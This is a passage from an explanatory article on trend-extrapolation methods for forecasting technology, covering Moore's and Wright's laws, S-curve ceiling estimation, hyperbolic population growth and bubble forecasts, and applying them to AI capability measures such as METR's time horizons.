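The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons, costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast, although few of the series were long enough to test this.

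Other methods have sometimes beaten Moore's law. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation methods, describes a model of concrete skyscrapers that also tracked progress in the concrete they were built from. The model used the Lotka–Volterra equations, developed in ecology for interacting species, and predicted held-out data significantly better than Moore's law or a logistic curve. This is a good reason to look at what a technology depends on, but one case is little evidence of how often the extra detail would help.

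### Progress with time or with production

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing, proposed that costs depend on experience rather than time. Wright's law says that the cost of a product falls by a constant percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. If x is the logarithm of cumulative production, then

y = a + ωx

where ω is negative for a product that gets cheaper. A common explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

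Nagy and colleagues compared six such laws in hindcasts of 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. Besides Moore's and Wright's laws, they tested a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag, a law based on annual production (economies of scale), and two combinations. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's was close behind but slightly worse at long horizons. The law based on annual production did worse at short horizons. A combination of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but made such large and inconsistent errors out of sample that the researchers left it out of the final comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

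Moore's and Wright's laws performed so similarly because production usually grows exponentially too. If log cumulative production x rises by r each year, then t = (x − x_0)/r. Moore's law says that log cost changes by μ each year, so substituting for t gives a straight line in x with slope μ/r, which is Wright's law with ω = μ/r. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. The solar module data in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) match this closely. Log cost fell by 0.121 a year and log cumulative production rose by 0.318, a ratio of −0.381. The directly estimated ω was −0.380, which means costs fell about 23% with every doubling of cumulative production.

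Cumulative production also grows at a nearly steady rate, because one good or bad year changes the running total only slightly. An approximation derived by Lafond and colleagues implies that if production grows by about 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production fluctuates only about a fifth as much as that of annual production.

Lafond and colleagues turned Wright's law into a random walk in which each year's change in cost depends on that year's change in cumulative production. The variance of its forecast error is

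σ² × [ τ + (sum of future changes in x)² / (sum of squared past changes in x) ]

If x always grows by r, the fraction becomes (τr)²/(mr²) = τ²/m, and the formula reduces to the one for Moore's law. In hindcasts of 51 technologies, the two laws' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Both forecasts start from the latest cost and follow nearly the same slope, so they end up close together. A later shock usually moves the actual cost to the same side of both. Agreement between the forecasts therefore adds very little evidence that either is right.

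Wright's law did slightly better in these tests, but Lafond and colleagues gave it actual future production figures, which no forecaster would have known. They consider Moore's law simpler and almost as accurate for an ordinary forecast to a given date. Wright's law is more useful for asking what would happen if a government increased production, provided that higher production causes costs to fall. The correlation does not establish that, because cheaper products also sell more.

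Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when production growth changes. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that if solar and wind deployment kept growing at current rates, the two would supply all useful energy by about 2036, so that growth has to slow before then. Their median forecast for the cost of solar in 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law, and $12–15 under Wright's law with plausible deployment scenarios. They consider it an open question which law to use. Likewise, a trend in time and a trend in computing power forecast the same AI progress as long as computing power grows at a constant rate, so the time trend's past accuracy is little evidence of what would happen if that growth slowed.

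### Later tests on energy costs

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made a more recent comparison, for energy technologies, in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They used versions of Moore's and Wright's laws to make forecasts from various past years, then compared these and expert forecasts collected by other researchers with actual costs in 2019. The models' median forecasts were closer than the experts' to the average observed cost for five of the six technologies, and the models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges were much more likely to contain it. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, gives more detail. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) also describe the familiar problem of expert overconfidence in *A strategy to improve expert technology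 forecasts*.

But both the models and the experts overestimated costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, driven by policies and by social and market forces. If so, the misses had a common cause, and neither they nor the models' better record should count as five independent results. The forecasts also reached at most ten years ahead. Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts erred in the opposite direction, so forecasters have no obvious correction to apply.

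Farmer and Lafond's forecast of solar module prices can now also be checked against later data. They started from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt and used 33 past price changes and the larger autocorrelation. Their parameters imply a median of about $0.30 for 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the typical module cost that year at $260 per kilowatt, or $0.26 per watt. The forecast is in 2013 dollars and the outcome in 2020 dollars, so the actual fall was somewhat larger than these figures suggest. The forecast did well, but the test was easy to pass, because the 95% interval ran from about $0.07 to $1.25 and prices could have risen by 50% without falling outside it.

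Baumgärtner and Farmer say that renewable costs have typically stayed within the 95% intervals of forecasts made with this method. Farmer helped develop the method, so an independent count would be more convincing. Large models of energy and the economy have a worse record. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* notes that most of them historically overestimated the costs of renewables. Outdated starting costs seem to be part of the problem. When Baumgärtner and Farmer examined about 570 scenario projections from 13 such models, 85% of the solar projections were above the pair's own median forecast, and correcting the starting costs removed most of the gap.

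*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a way to forecast costs for technologies with too little history to fit a trend. Experts rate how complex and customised the technology is, and the forecaster then uses the learning rates of similar technologies. In a check on solar and wind technologies, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. A similar method might help with a new AI benchmark with only two or three scores.

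### How far the results apply to AI

Choosing the 53 technologies with hindsight probably made Farmer and Lafond's errors look smaller than they would have been in practice. Dropping a series that was flat throughout, as some commodity prices were, should have little effect on the measured errors, because the size of the expected error doesn't depend on the drift. Dropping technologies that improved for a while and then stalled or reversed is more worrying. They produce some of the largest forecast errors, and they are more likely to be dropped because they show no significant improvement over the whole period. Farmer and Lafond checked that their results survived removing half of the technologies at random, but the halves all came from the same 53. Restoring the other 13 would probably also make the long-range forecasts look more over-optimistic, since they were already too optimistic for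 technologies selected because they had improved.

Unlike benchmark scores, costs can keep falling by the same percentage for decades without reaching a limit. The random walk is therefore better suited to METR's time horizon or an index with no maximum than to benchmark scores. Even those measures fit it imperfectly when the forecaster uses a frontier series, because the changes in such a series are never negative and so cannot follow a normal distribution. Farmer and Lafond also had problems with units, since the price of a television set does not reflect the enormous improvement in quality. They expect that cleaner data would have improved the forecasts, but benchmark data are not much cleaner, because they include faulty questions and memorised answers.

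AI is also improving faster than anything in the test. METR's original doubling time of 207 days corresponds to a drift of about 1.2 a year, compared with 0.84 for DNA sequencing, the fastest of the 53 technologies. This matters because faster-improving technologies were noisier. A straight line through Farmer and Lafond's estimates gives

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly improvement in logs)

and explains 87% of the variation in noise. They offer two possible explanations: that faster progress involves riskier investments, or that it amplifies fluctuations. By this formula, a technology that improves by 0.1 a year has noise of 0.096, and one that improves by 0.5 has noise of 0.40. Five years ahead with m = 20, the 95% interval is a factor of 1.7 either way for the slower technology and 8 for the faster one.

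But the two forecasts are about equally uncertain when measured in time. The slower technology could be 5.0 years of average progress ahead of or behind its median forecast, and the faster one 4.2 years. In both cases, the pessimistic end of a five-year forecast is close to no progress. Transistors were much less noisy than the line predicts, so their figure is 2.5 years. A steep trend is therefore no more reliable than a shallow one for forecasting when something will happen.

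An exponential trend can also slow down for reasons that are hard to see in the total cost. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, have not fallen. They suspect that larger turbines are harder to install and that this cancels out the gains from experience. As turbines get cheaper, the other costs make up more of the total, so they forecast that wind power will approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. By contrast, both parts of solar's investment cost have fallen by about 12% a year.

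Suppose that 80% of a technology's cost falls by 4% a year and the rest stays constant. The total falls by 3.2% in the first year and is still falling by 2.9% a year a decade later, a difference that noise of 5% a year would easily hide. After 40 years the rate is down to 1.8%. Someone who tracked the two parts separately could see the slowdown much earlier, but would have to choose how to model them. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for producing hydrogen, found that different defensible models gave substantially different forecasts even with the same learning rate. Baumgärtner and Farmer's wind results held up when they withheld the latest data and forecast them, but they say their two global series are too short to test the global forecasts meaningfully. Progress on an AI benchmark could slow in the same way if models kept improving on most of its tasks but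 not on the rest.

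## S-curves and the problem of estimating a ceiling

An exponential trend grows without bound, so it must eventually fail to predict any quantity that has a limit. An S-curve levels off at a limit, but its forecast then depends on where that limit is.

### Logistic and Gompertz curves

In the logistic curve, y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), the ceiling L affects growth from the start. The proportional growth rate at any level y is k(1 − y/L), which is close to k at first and falls to k/2 by t₀, when y is half of L. The time t₀ is the inflection point, where yearly gains stop growing and start shrinking.

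The main alternative is the Gompertz curve, which the actuary Benjamin Gompertz devised in 1825 to describe human mortality:

y = L × exp(−e^(−k(t − t₀)))

In a Gompertz curve, L and t₀ mean the same as before, but k controls how quickly growth fades. The proportional growth rate is k × ln(L/y), and it shrinks by a constant percentage each period from the start. The inflection comes at 37% of the ceiling, compared with 50% for a logistic curve, so more of the rise comes after it. If yearly gains peak when a series stands at 50, a logistic curve implies a ceiling of 100 and a Gompertz curve implies one of about 136.

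### Why early data barely constrain the ceiling

The table below shows six values of an invented index and two logistic curves fitted to them by least squares on the log-odds, one with its ceiling fixed at 100 and the other at 1,000.

| Period | Observed | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.70 | 2.69 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 3.63 | 3.61 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 4.86 | 4.84 |
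| 4 | 6.5 | 6.49 | 6.48 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 8.62 | 8.68 |
| 10 | | 30 | 37 |
| 15 | | 67 | 142 |
| 20 | | 90 | 418 |
| 30 | | 99 | 931 |

The two curves never differ by more than 0.06 over the six observations. The curve with the lower ceiling fits slightly better, but the other would have fit better if the last observation had been 8.8 instead of 8.6. The inflection comes at about period 13 on the curve with the lower ceiling and about period 21 on the other.

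The data can't show which ceiling is right because a ceiling affects early growth only through the term y/L in the growth-rate formula. With a ceiling of 100, the growth rate falls from 30.0% to 28.0% over the six observations, and with a ceiling of 1,000 it falls from 29.3% to 29.1%. To tell the curves apart, a forecaster would have to detect a slowdown of two percentage points in a series whose measurement errors may well be larger than that.

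The choice of curve matters even more, and it largely determines the ceiling in a forecast like this. A Gompertz curve fitted to the logarithms of the same six values has a ceiling of more than a billion, because its growth starts slowing immediately and these data show hardly any slowing.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that even perfect data may not be enough to estimate the ceiling of a sigmoid, or S-curve. Three exact observations identify a logistic curve, but only if the process really is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and only then slow down. Below that point, curves with different ceilings are identical, so no amount of data from that stage can distinguish them. Real processes can behave similarly. For example, if a product's early adopters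 differ from everyone else, early sales may contain no information about how many other people will eventually buy it.

### How far fitted ceilings miss

Curves fitted before the true inflection point tend to underestimate the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues find that the estimated ceiling drifts towards about twice the latest value, and the estimated inflection point drifts towards the present. In their simulated epidemic, the predicted inflection kept moving later as new data arrived, until the real one came. A forecaster using such a fit would have repeatedly announced that growth was about to slow.

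Forecasters have made the same mistake with real epidemics. Sandberg and colleagues cite a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that used a logistic model to predict that COVID-19 would peak that October, with a total of about 14 million infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. Estimates of the ceiling can also be unstable when the data are much smoother. *Logistic Curve Models of CO2 Accumulation* (2020) fitted logistic curves to atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements and found that the best-fitting maximum varied significantly with the year in which the data ended.

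Theodore Modis and Alain Debecker measured errors in the estimated ceiling by fitting some 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data with known ceilings. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) gives the rule of thumb that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling will be below 20% with 90% confidence.

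The rule is hard to apply because telling whether the data cover half the curve requires knowing the ceiling. Checking against the fitted curve won't help, because if fitted ceilings drift towards twice the latest value, a series will look about half complete whether or not it is.

*Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) warns that all fitting programs are biased towards a low ceiling and that noisier data make the bias worse. Modis compensates by fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest ceiling, which usually comes from giving recent points more weight. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, though he notes that this was within the error he expected.

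A more recent Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), also finds that standard methods can still underestimate the ceiling when the data cover 30% of the curve, and that the estimates vary widely. Wagenvoort corrects for the underestimation by simulating data from the fitted curve, measuring how far the fitting method underestimates the simulated ceilings, and adjusting the original estimate accordingly.

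Outside knowledge about the process also helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and estimated the ceiling from five noisy points before the inflection, repeating this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied the true rate. But they assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, a range centred on the true value, and a forecaster with a real series wouldn't know where to centre the range.

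### Contests between growth curves

Researchers have also tested S-curves on real technologies. Peg Young published a competition between growth-curve models in 1993, which Sandberg and colleagues cite when discussing which curve suits which data. Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam's *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995) compared 17 models on 25 series of telephone ownership from 15 countries and scored the forecasts on the last 10 or 11 years of data. Their *Technological Forecasting* (1998) listed 29 candidate growth curves.

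With that many models, choosing one is itself a forecasting problem. In the later paper, Meade and Islam sorted the 29 models into three classes by when the inflection occurs. They then simulated data from known curves and tested whether goodness of fit and the stability of the fit could identify the right model. They found the class easier to identify than the best model, so they combined forecasts from several models. Combining forecasts is sensible when nobody can tell which model is right, but if all the models underestimate the ceiling, their average will too.

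Wagenvoort's thesis compares S-curves on 120 historical series of technology adoption and finds that adoption is consistently asymmetric. A Bertalanffy–Richards curve, which has an extra parameter for asymmetry, gave the best out-of-sample fit when that parameter had the same value for every technology. However, the thesis used only series that covered a complete S-curve, so the result applies to technologies that did level off, and a forecaster in the middle of a rise can't be sure that the trend will do the same.

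Those studies mostly concern how many people adopt a technology. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) examined how well technologies perform, which is a closer parallel to AI benchmarks. It covered 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory and car batteries. Each series recorded the best performance of any product on sale, such as lumens per watt for a type of lamp. The researchers fitted every model to the earlier years, forecast the last five, and adjusted each forecast to start from the last known value.

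Their own model, Step And Wait, assumes that performance stays flat for a while and then jumps. It predicts the length of the wait and the size of the jump from the technology's own history and the typical behaviour of the other technologies. The table shows the median errors and the skill scores calculated from them. The Bass model is an S-curve based on how new products spread by word of mouth.

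| Method | Median error | Skill against "no change" |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| No change | 0.24 | 0 |
| Logistic | 0.27 | −0.13 |
| Bass | 0.28 | −0.17 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | −0.29 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | −0.88 |

Step And Wait performed best, and its error fell to 0.13 when Sood and colleagues added variables such as the number of competing technologies, although its percentage error rose slightly. Sood and colleagues had also invented the model, and they tested each technology over only one period. More surprisingly, all three S-curves did worse than assuming no progress at all, and the exponential did worse still.

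This has a lot to do with how slowly these technologies improved. By the model's estimates, half of them went more than four and a half years between improvements, so a typical technology improved about once during the five-year test. AI records have recently come every few weeks or months, so a "no change" forecast would do far worse over five years of AI progress. The result carries over to very short horizons, because a frontier series is also flat between releases and a smooth curve predicts gains that haven't happened yet.

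Simple methods also did well in *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies* (MacRae, 2018), which tested four S-curve models on 25 technologies that newer ones were replacing. The logistic and Bass models did best, but a straight line through the last three observations consistently matched or beat them at short horizons. An S-curve's extra parameter is therefore justified only if it improves forecasts at longer horizons, where they depend most on the ceiling.

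### A sigmoid fitted to METR's time horizons

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a February 2026 preprint by Ge, Bastani and Bastani, is the best-known attempt to find an inflection point in AI progress. METR had reported that an S-curve fitted to its time horizons had an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (released in November 2025), and estimated that the inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

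The fit itself was simple. They took each model's 50% time horizon h and release date d, and chose the three parameters of

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

to minimise the mean squared error. Here σ is the logistic function and γ is the ceiling. The error was 27.37, compared with 339.93 for METR's exponential. The square roots of these figures, about 5 and 18, are typical misses, and the unit must be minutes, because a typical miss of 18 hours would be longer than any time horizon in the data.

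The S-curve's win is less decisive than it looks because the comparison is biased in its favour. The comparison uses squared errors in the time horizon itself, which Ge and colleagues minimised, while METR minimised squared errors in its logarithm. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a fair test. The S-curve also has one more parameter, and all the errors were measured on the same data used to fit the curves.

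Fitting the raw time horizon also lets the latest models dominate the fit. With errors measured in minutes, a curve that put GPT-2's two-second horizon at 200 seconds would add only about 11 to the sum of squared errors, while a 10% miss on o3's 110-minute horizon would add 121. The early models, which provide most of the evidence for exponential growth, therefore have almost no influence on the fit. Only three of the 15 models came out after the fitted inflection, so the evidence of a slowdown comes largely from them.

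Ge and colleagues also propose an explanation for why progress might look exponential and then stop. Their two-part model splits a model's ability into a base component, which comes from more data and larger models, and a reasoning component, which only reasoning models have:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each component follows its own logistic curve over time. Because the components multiply, a new one can keep the product growing as an old one levels off. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced logistic curves keeps growing roughly exponentially, though at a declining rate, until the last inflection, and then flattens. They estimate the inflection at 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Their forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off.

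The idea is plausible, since the first reasoning models arrived just as many researchers thought progress was slowing, but the data don't establish the plateau. Any model made of a fixed number of S-curves must level off, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that theirs assumes no further breakthrough of that size. They also published four months before the reasoning curve's inflection point, when estimates of its ceiling are least reliable.

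The errors Ge and colleagues report for this model are also hard to interpret. The mean squared error is 203.69 with logistic components and 2,874.67 with exponential components. But if the reasoning term shrinks to almost nothing, the exponential version becomes METR's own curve, which has an error of only 339.93. The exponential version could therefore have matched METR's curve, and its error is eight times larger only because it was fitted to a different target, AI models' success or failure on individual tasks. The errors partly reflect what each model was fitted to, so they can't show which kind of growth is right.

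Later measurements provide a better test of the single S-curve. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection. OpenAI's o3 came out seven weeks before the fitted inflection. Growth at METR's original rate would have raised the time horizon from o3's level to about 130 minutes by the inflection, which implies a ceiling of a little over four hours. METR's May 2026 figure for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

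METR had since changed its tasks and warned that horizons this long were unreliable, but the measurement would have to be almost four times the true value for the ceiling to hold. A Gompertz curve with the same inflection would level off at about six hours, which is also too low. No S-curve with an inflection in June 2025 can fit, because S-curves are steepest at the inflection. The time horizon took six years to reach two hours, then gained about 14 more in the next eleven months.

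Ge and colleagues say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and never offered their curve as a rigorous forecast. Their estimate of the inflection point was wrong, but much of their broader claim holds. The data available in early 2026 couldn't rule out a plateau, and a close in-sample fit was no reason to trust any of the curves. The exponential forecast was fragile too, though it erred by being too low. Extending METR's original doubling time from o3 gives a time horizon of only six or seven hours by the spring of 2026.

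Their two-part model is harder to dismiss, because it did not predict a plateau until after July 2026. METR's November report of rapid improvement shows no sign of one so far. If a plateau does come later, it would support the general idea of staggered S-curves, but not the predicted dates.

### Known and unknown ceilings

A benchmark score suits an S-curve much better, because its ceiling is known and the forecaster has to estimate only k and t₀. In the invented example, knowing that the ceiling was 100 would have removed most of the disagreement about period 20. Sandberg and colleagues discuss a rule of thumb that S-curve forecasts become reliable once a series has passed a third of its ceiling. They think the rule could be trusted only if independent evidence establishes the ceiling, and even then the forecaster may need to know whether the curve is symmetric.

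Faulty questions lower a benchmark's ceiling, which affects forecasts most when scores are already close to it. If a model scores 80% and its log-odds of success rise by 1 a year, next year's forecast is 92% with a ceiling of 100%, but 82% with a ceiling of 84%, the rough figure for SWE-bench Verified. If the best score is only 20%, the forecasts are 40% and 39%, so the forecaster can safely ignore the lower ceiling for a while.

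A benchmark's ceiling is a property of the test. When scores level off at 98%, models have almost no questions left to get right, but their underlying ability may still be growing as fast as before. A series of benchmarks flattening out therefore does not show that AI progress is following an S-curve.

The ECI and METR's time horizon have no known maximum. Modis argues that a forecaster should have a good reason to expect logistic growth, such as knowing that something is multiplying while competing for a limited resource. In an epidemic, the size of the population limits the number of infections. Forecasters would have to estimate a similar limit for AI capability from evidence about what drives progress, such as the cost of training larger models, because they can't estimate it from the time series until growth has clearly slowed.

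When there is no such evidence, Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth starts to slow sharply early on. The alternative is to learn from similar cases. Wagenvoort's thesis uses the regularities in its 120 completed series to produce a range of forecasts, and reports that the range is well calibrated. Its median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 80 petawatt-hours a year, with a 90% interval from 13 to 470. The top of that interval is 36 times the bottom, even with decades of solar data and many finished curves for comparison. AI forecasters have no comparable collection of curves, because no general measure of AI capability has levelled off yet.

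## Projecting self-similar patterns and cycles

Forecasters who can't estimate a ceiling sometimes look for a pattern that repeats, either on a different scale (self-similarity) or at regular intervals (a cycle). In a self-similar series, random fluctuations may look alike over a month and over a decade, growth may speed up in a regular way towards a fixed date, or a past episode may have the same shape as recent data.

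### Long memory in forecast errors

In a statistically self-similar series, the variance of the change over τ years, measured around the trend, is

variance = K² × τ^(2H)

where K is the standard deviation of a one-year change. H is the Hurst exponent, which takes its name from Harold Hurst, a hydrologist who studied the Nile. An ordinary random walk has H = 0.5, so the uncertainty grows with the square root of the horizon. If H is between 0.5 and 1, the series has long memory, which means that fast periods tend to follow fast periods even over long spans. Sixteen years ahead, the standard deviation is 4 times the one-year figure when H is 0.5 and 8 times when H is 0.75, so a forecaster who wrongly assumed a random walk would publish intervals half as wide as they should be.

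Long memory would also change the forecast itself. In the standard model of long memory, the correlation between changes over successive periods of equal length is 2^(2H−1) − 1. For H = 0.75 that is 0.41, whether the periods are years or decades. The model that Farmer and Lafond fitted to technology costs gives a similar correlation between successive years, 0.45, but only about 0.02 between successive decades, so under their model a decade of exceptional progress is almost no reason to expect another.

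Farmer and Lafond had thought long memory highly plausible because it arises naturally when the process behind a series changes over time, as often happens with technology. They neither investigated it further nor ruled it out once their simpler model matched how errors grew with the forecast horizon τ. They also note that if the drift varies, squared errors can grow faster than τ², and so faster than they would with any H below 1. That could easily happen with AI, where Epoch AI already fits a steeper trend to reasoning models than to other models.

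AI series are too short to settle the question. To tell an H of 0.5 from one of 0.75, a forecaster could compare the variance of four-year changes with that of one-year changes. The four-year variance should be 4 times as large if H is 0.5 and 8 times as large if H is 0.75. But METR's series is long enough for only one non-overlapping four-year change, which isn't enough to estimate a variance.

### Growth towards a finite date

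In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate is not constant but rises with the level of the series:

dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k), which gives N = C / (t₀ − t)^k

Here a, C and k are constants, and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. When k = 1, each doubling takes half of the remaining time, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. A series that stands at 1 when 80 years remain before t₀ reaches 2 at 40 years, 4 at 20 years and 8 at 10 years. The curve is exactly self-similar because the last 40 years look like the last 80 with time halved and height doubled.

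The best-known hyperbolic forecast concerns the world's population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might overcome environmental dangers more effectively and grow faster. They fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and got k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87, with a stated uncertainty of 5.5 years. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by only about 7%. They gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026, choosing the exact day as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

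The table compares their formula with a baseline in which the population keeps growing after 1960 at its average rate from 1927 to 1960. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, say that the population reached 2 billion in 1927 and 3 billion in 1960, an average growth rate of 1.23% a year. Populations in the table are in billions.

| Year | Actual | Hyperbolic formula | Constant growth rate |
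|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 1987 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| 1999 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| 2023 | 8.1 | 54 | 6.5 |

The formula did well for almost four decades. Its skill against the baseline, with errors on a log scale, is 0.42 for the first three dates, but adding the 2023 forecast lowers it to −2.0. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes an essay by the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that conventional projections repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s and that the hyperbola consistently beat them.

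The population fell below the forecast curve around 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), but the growth rate had departed from the curve much earlier. Average growth was 2.1% a year from 1960 to 1974, 1.7% from then until 1987, and 1.5% until 1999, while the formula implied 1.7%, 2.2% and 3.0%. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published an article on the forecast titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population was still above the forecast, but its growth had been slowing for years. Tests of a forecast of accelerating growth should therefore check whether the growth rate is still rising, because a quantity that is ahead of the forecast can stay ahead long after its growth starts to slow.

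Von Foerster and colleagues also offered a kind of hindcast, calculating that Charlemagne, with the evidence available to him, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But they measured these errors against their own fitted date, so the exercise shows only that successive fits would have converged on that date, not that anything would happen then.

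Even the date was less certain than the 5.5 years suggest. Johansen and Sornette, who had data up to 1998, describe such direct fits as highly degenerate, meaning that many parameter values fit almost equally well. They obtained usable fits with t₀ fixed at 2030, 2040 or 2050. When they let t₀ vary and added a constant to the formula, they got 2078. Their preferred estimate, which also drew on economic data, was 2052 ± 10 years. *End of the world in 2026?*, an interactive demonstration, gets a reasonably good fit with a date around 2100. Moving t₀ has little effect on the shape of the curve far from that date, much as changing the ceiling of an S-curve has little effect on its early part.

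Defenders say critics take the infinity too literally. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, notes that the 1960 paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster and his colleagues expected society to develop some way of controlling its numbers. Time (1960) reported that von Foerster didn't really believe the outcome would literally happen. Johansen and Sornette likewise treat an infinite value as a mathematical idealisation that signals an abrupt change of regime. Growth did change, and the formula gives good reason to think the acceleration could not have continued.

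This is very vague as a forecast, though. Johansen and Sornette put the peak in the growth rate at 1970, about 80 years before their predicted date, and count it as part of the transition. They point out that 80 years is only 4% of the two millennia in their data. But a forecast that allows the change at any time in an 80-year window would be hard to refute, and someone planning schools or food supplies in 1960 needed to know in which decade the change would come.

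Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, makes a more testable prediction. He finds that the hyperbola fits only from about 1700 to 2000, with slower growth before then. He replaces the infinite value with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The population had already reached around 8.3 billion by October 2026, according to DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly below the United Nations figures that DeGeurin cites, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Even so, growth would have to stop almost immediately for his peak to be right.

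Some forecasters also fit faster-than-exponential curves to METR's time horizons. A doubling time that has shortened once is weak evidence for a hyperbola, because a jump from one exponential trend to a faster one would look the same. In a hyperbola, the doubling time shrinks by the same proportion with every doubling.

### Waves that speed up

Johansen and Sornette added waves to the accelerating curve. In the version that Sornette's group later used for asset prices, the logarithm of the price P before the critical date t_c is

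ln P = A + B(t_c − t)^α + C(t_c − t)^α × cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + φ)

The cosine depends on the logarithm of the time remaining, so the waves get shorter as t_c approaches, a pattern called log-periodicity. If ω is 9.06, each wave takes half as long as the one before, and peaks might come 32, 16, 8 and 4 months before t_c. The theory is that traders imitate one another, which drives prices up faster than exponentially until the bubble ends. Similar patterns appear in some models of how materials break under stress.

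The formula has seven parameters, compared with two for a straight line. Fitting it to the 12 models in METR's original trend would leave only five degrees of freedom for testing the fit. The problem is less severe with thousands of daily prices, but searching many assets will still turn up some good fits by chance.

Sornette's group designed an unusually careful test of forecasts made in advance to address that risk. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) scanned thousands of financial series each week for stretches that fitted the formula well. In November 2010 they listed 27 assets they believed were in bubbles and gave likely end dates for 25 of them. They kept the document secret to avoid influencing the markets but published its digital fingerprint, a string of characters that would change if anyone altered the text. They released the document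 in May 2011 and committed to reporting every forecast, including the failures.

Most of the 25 dated forecasts received the best of three possible scores, but the researchers awarded the scores themselves and described them as somewhat subjective. Their definition of a bubble's end includes levelling off, which is much more common than a crash.

The timing is even harder to interpret, because one fall across world markets could make many forecasts look accurate at once. More than 20 of the 27 assets had a major correction within three days of 10 November, the last day of data, and 23 of the 25 date ranges meant to cover the middle 90% of the fitted end dates had already begun by that day. If the forecasts' errors had a correlation of 0.8, all 25 together would be about as informative as 1.2 independent forecasts.

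A fair baseline would apply date ranges of the same length to randomly chosen assets, or to the same assets at random times, and count how often prices fell. The project's first report, *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2009), aimed to show that its forecasts were better than chance but said that "chance" remained to be quantified. Without that figure, the scores can't show how much skill the forecasts had. The sealed design is worth copying for AI forecasts, regardless of the formula's merits.

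These tests used populations and asset prices, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. Accelerating waves would be especially hard to find in a frontier series because its flat stretches and jumps depend on when companies release models.

### Copying an earlier episode

Analogue forecasting dispenses with an equation for growth. The forecaster takes the last m values of a series, slides a window of the same length along the earlier data, and measures how well each stretch matches:

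distance(s) = Σ (x_(T−i) − a − b × x_(s−i))², summing from i = 0 to m − 1

T is the present and s is the end of the earlier episode. The constants a and b shift and scale that episode to fit the recent one. The forecast for τ periods ahead is then a + b × x_(s+τ), which applies the same shift and scaling to what followed the earlier episode. Many forecasts average what followed several close matches.

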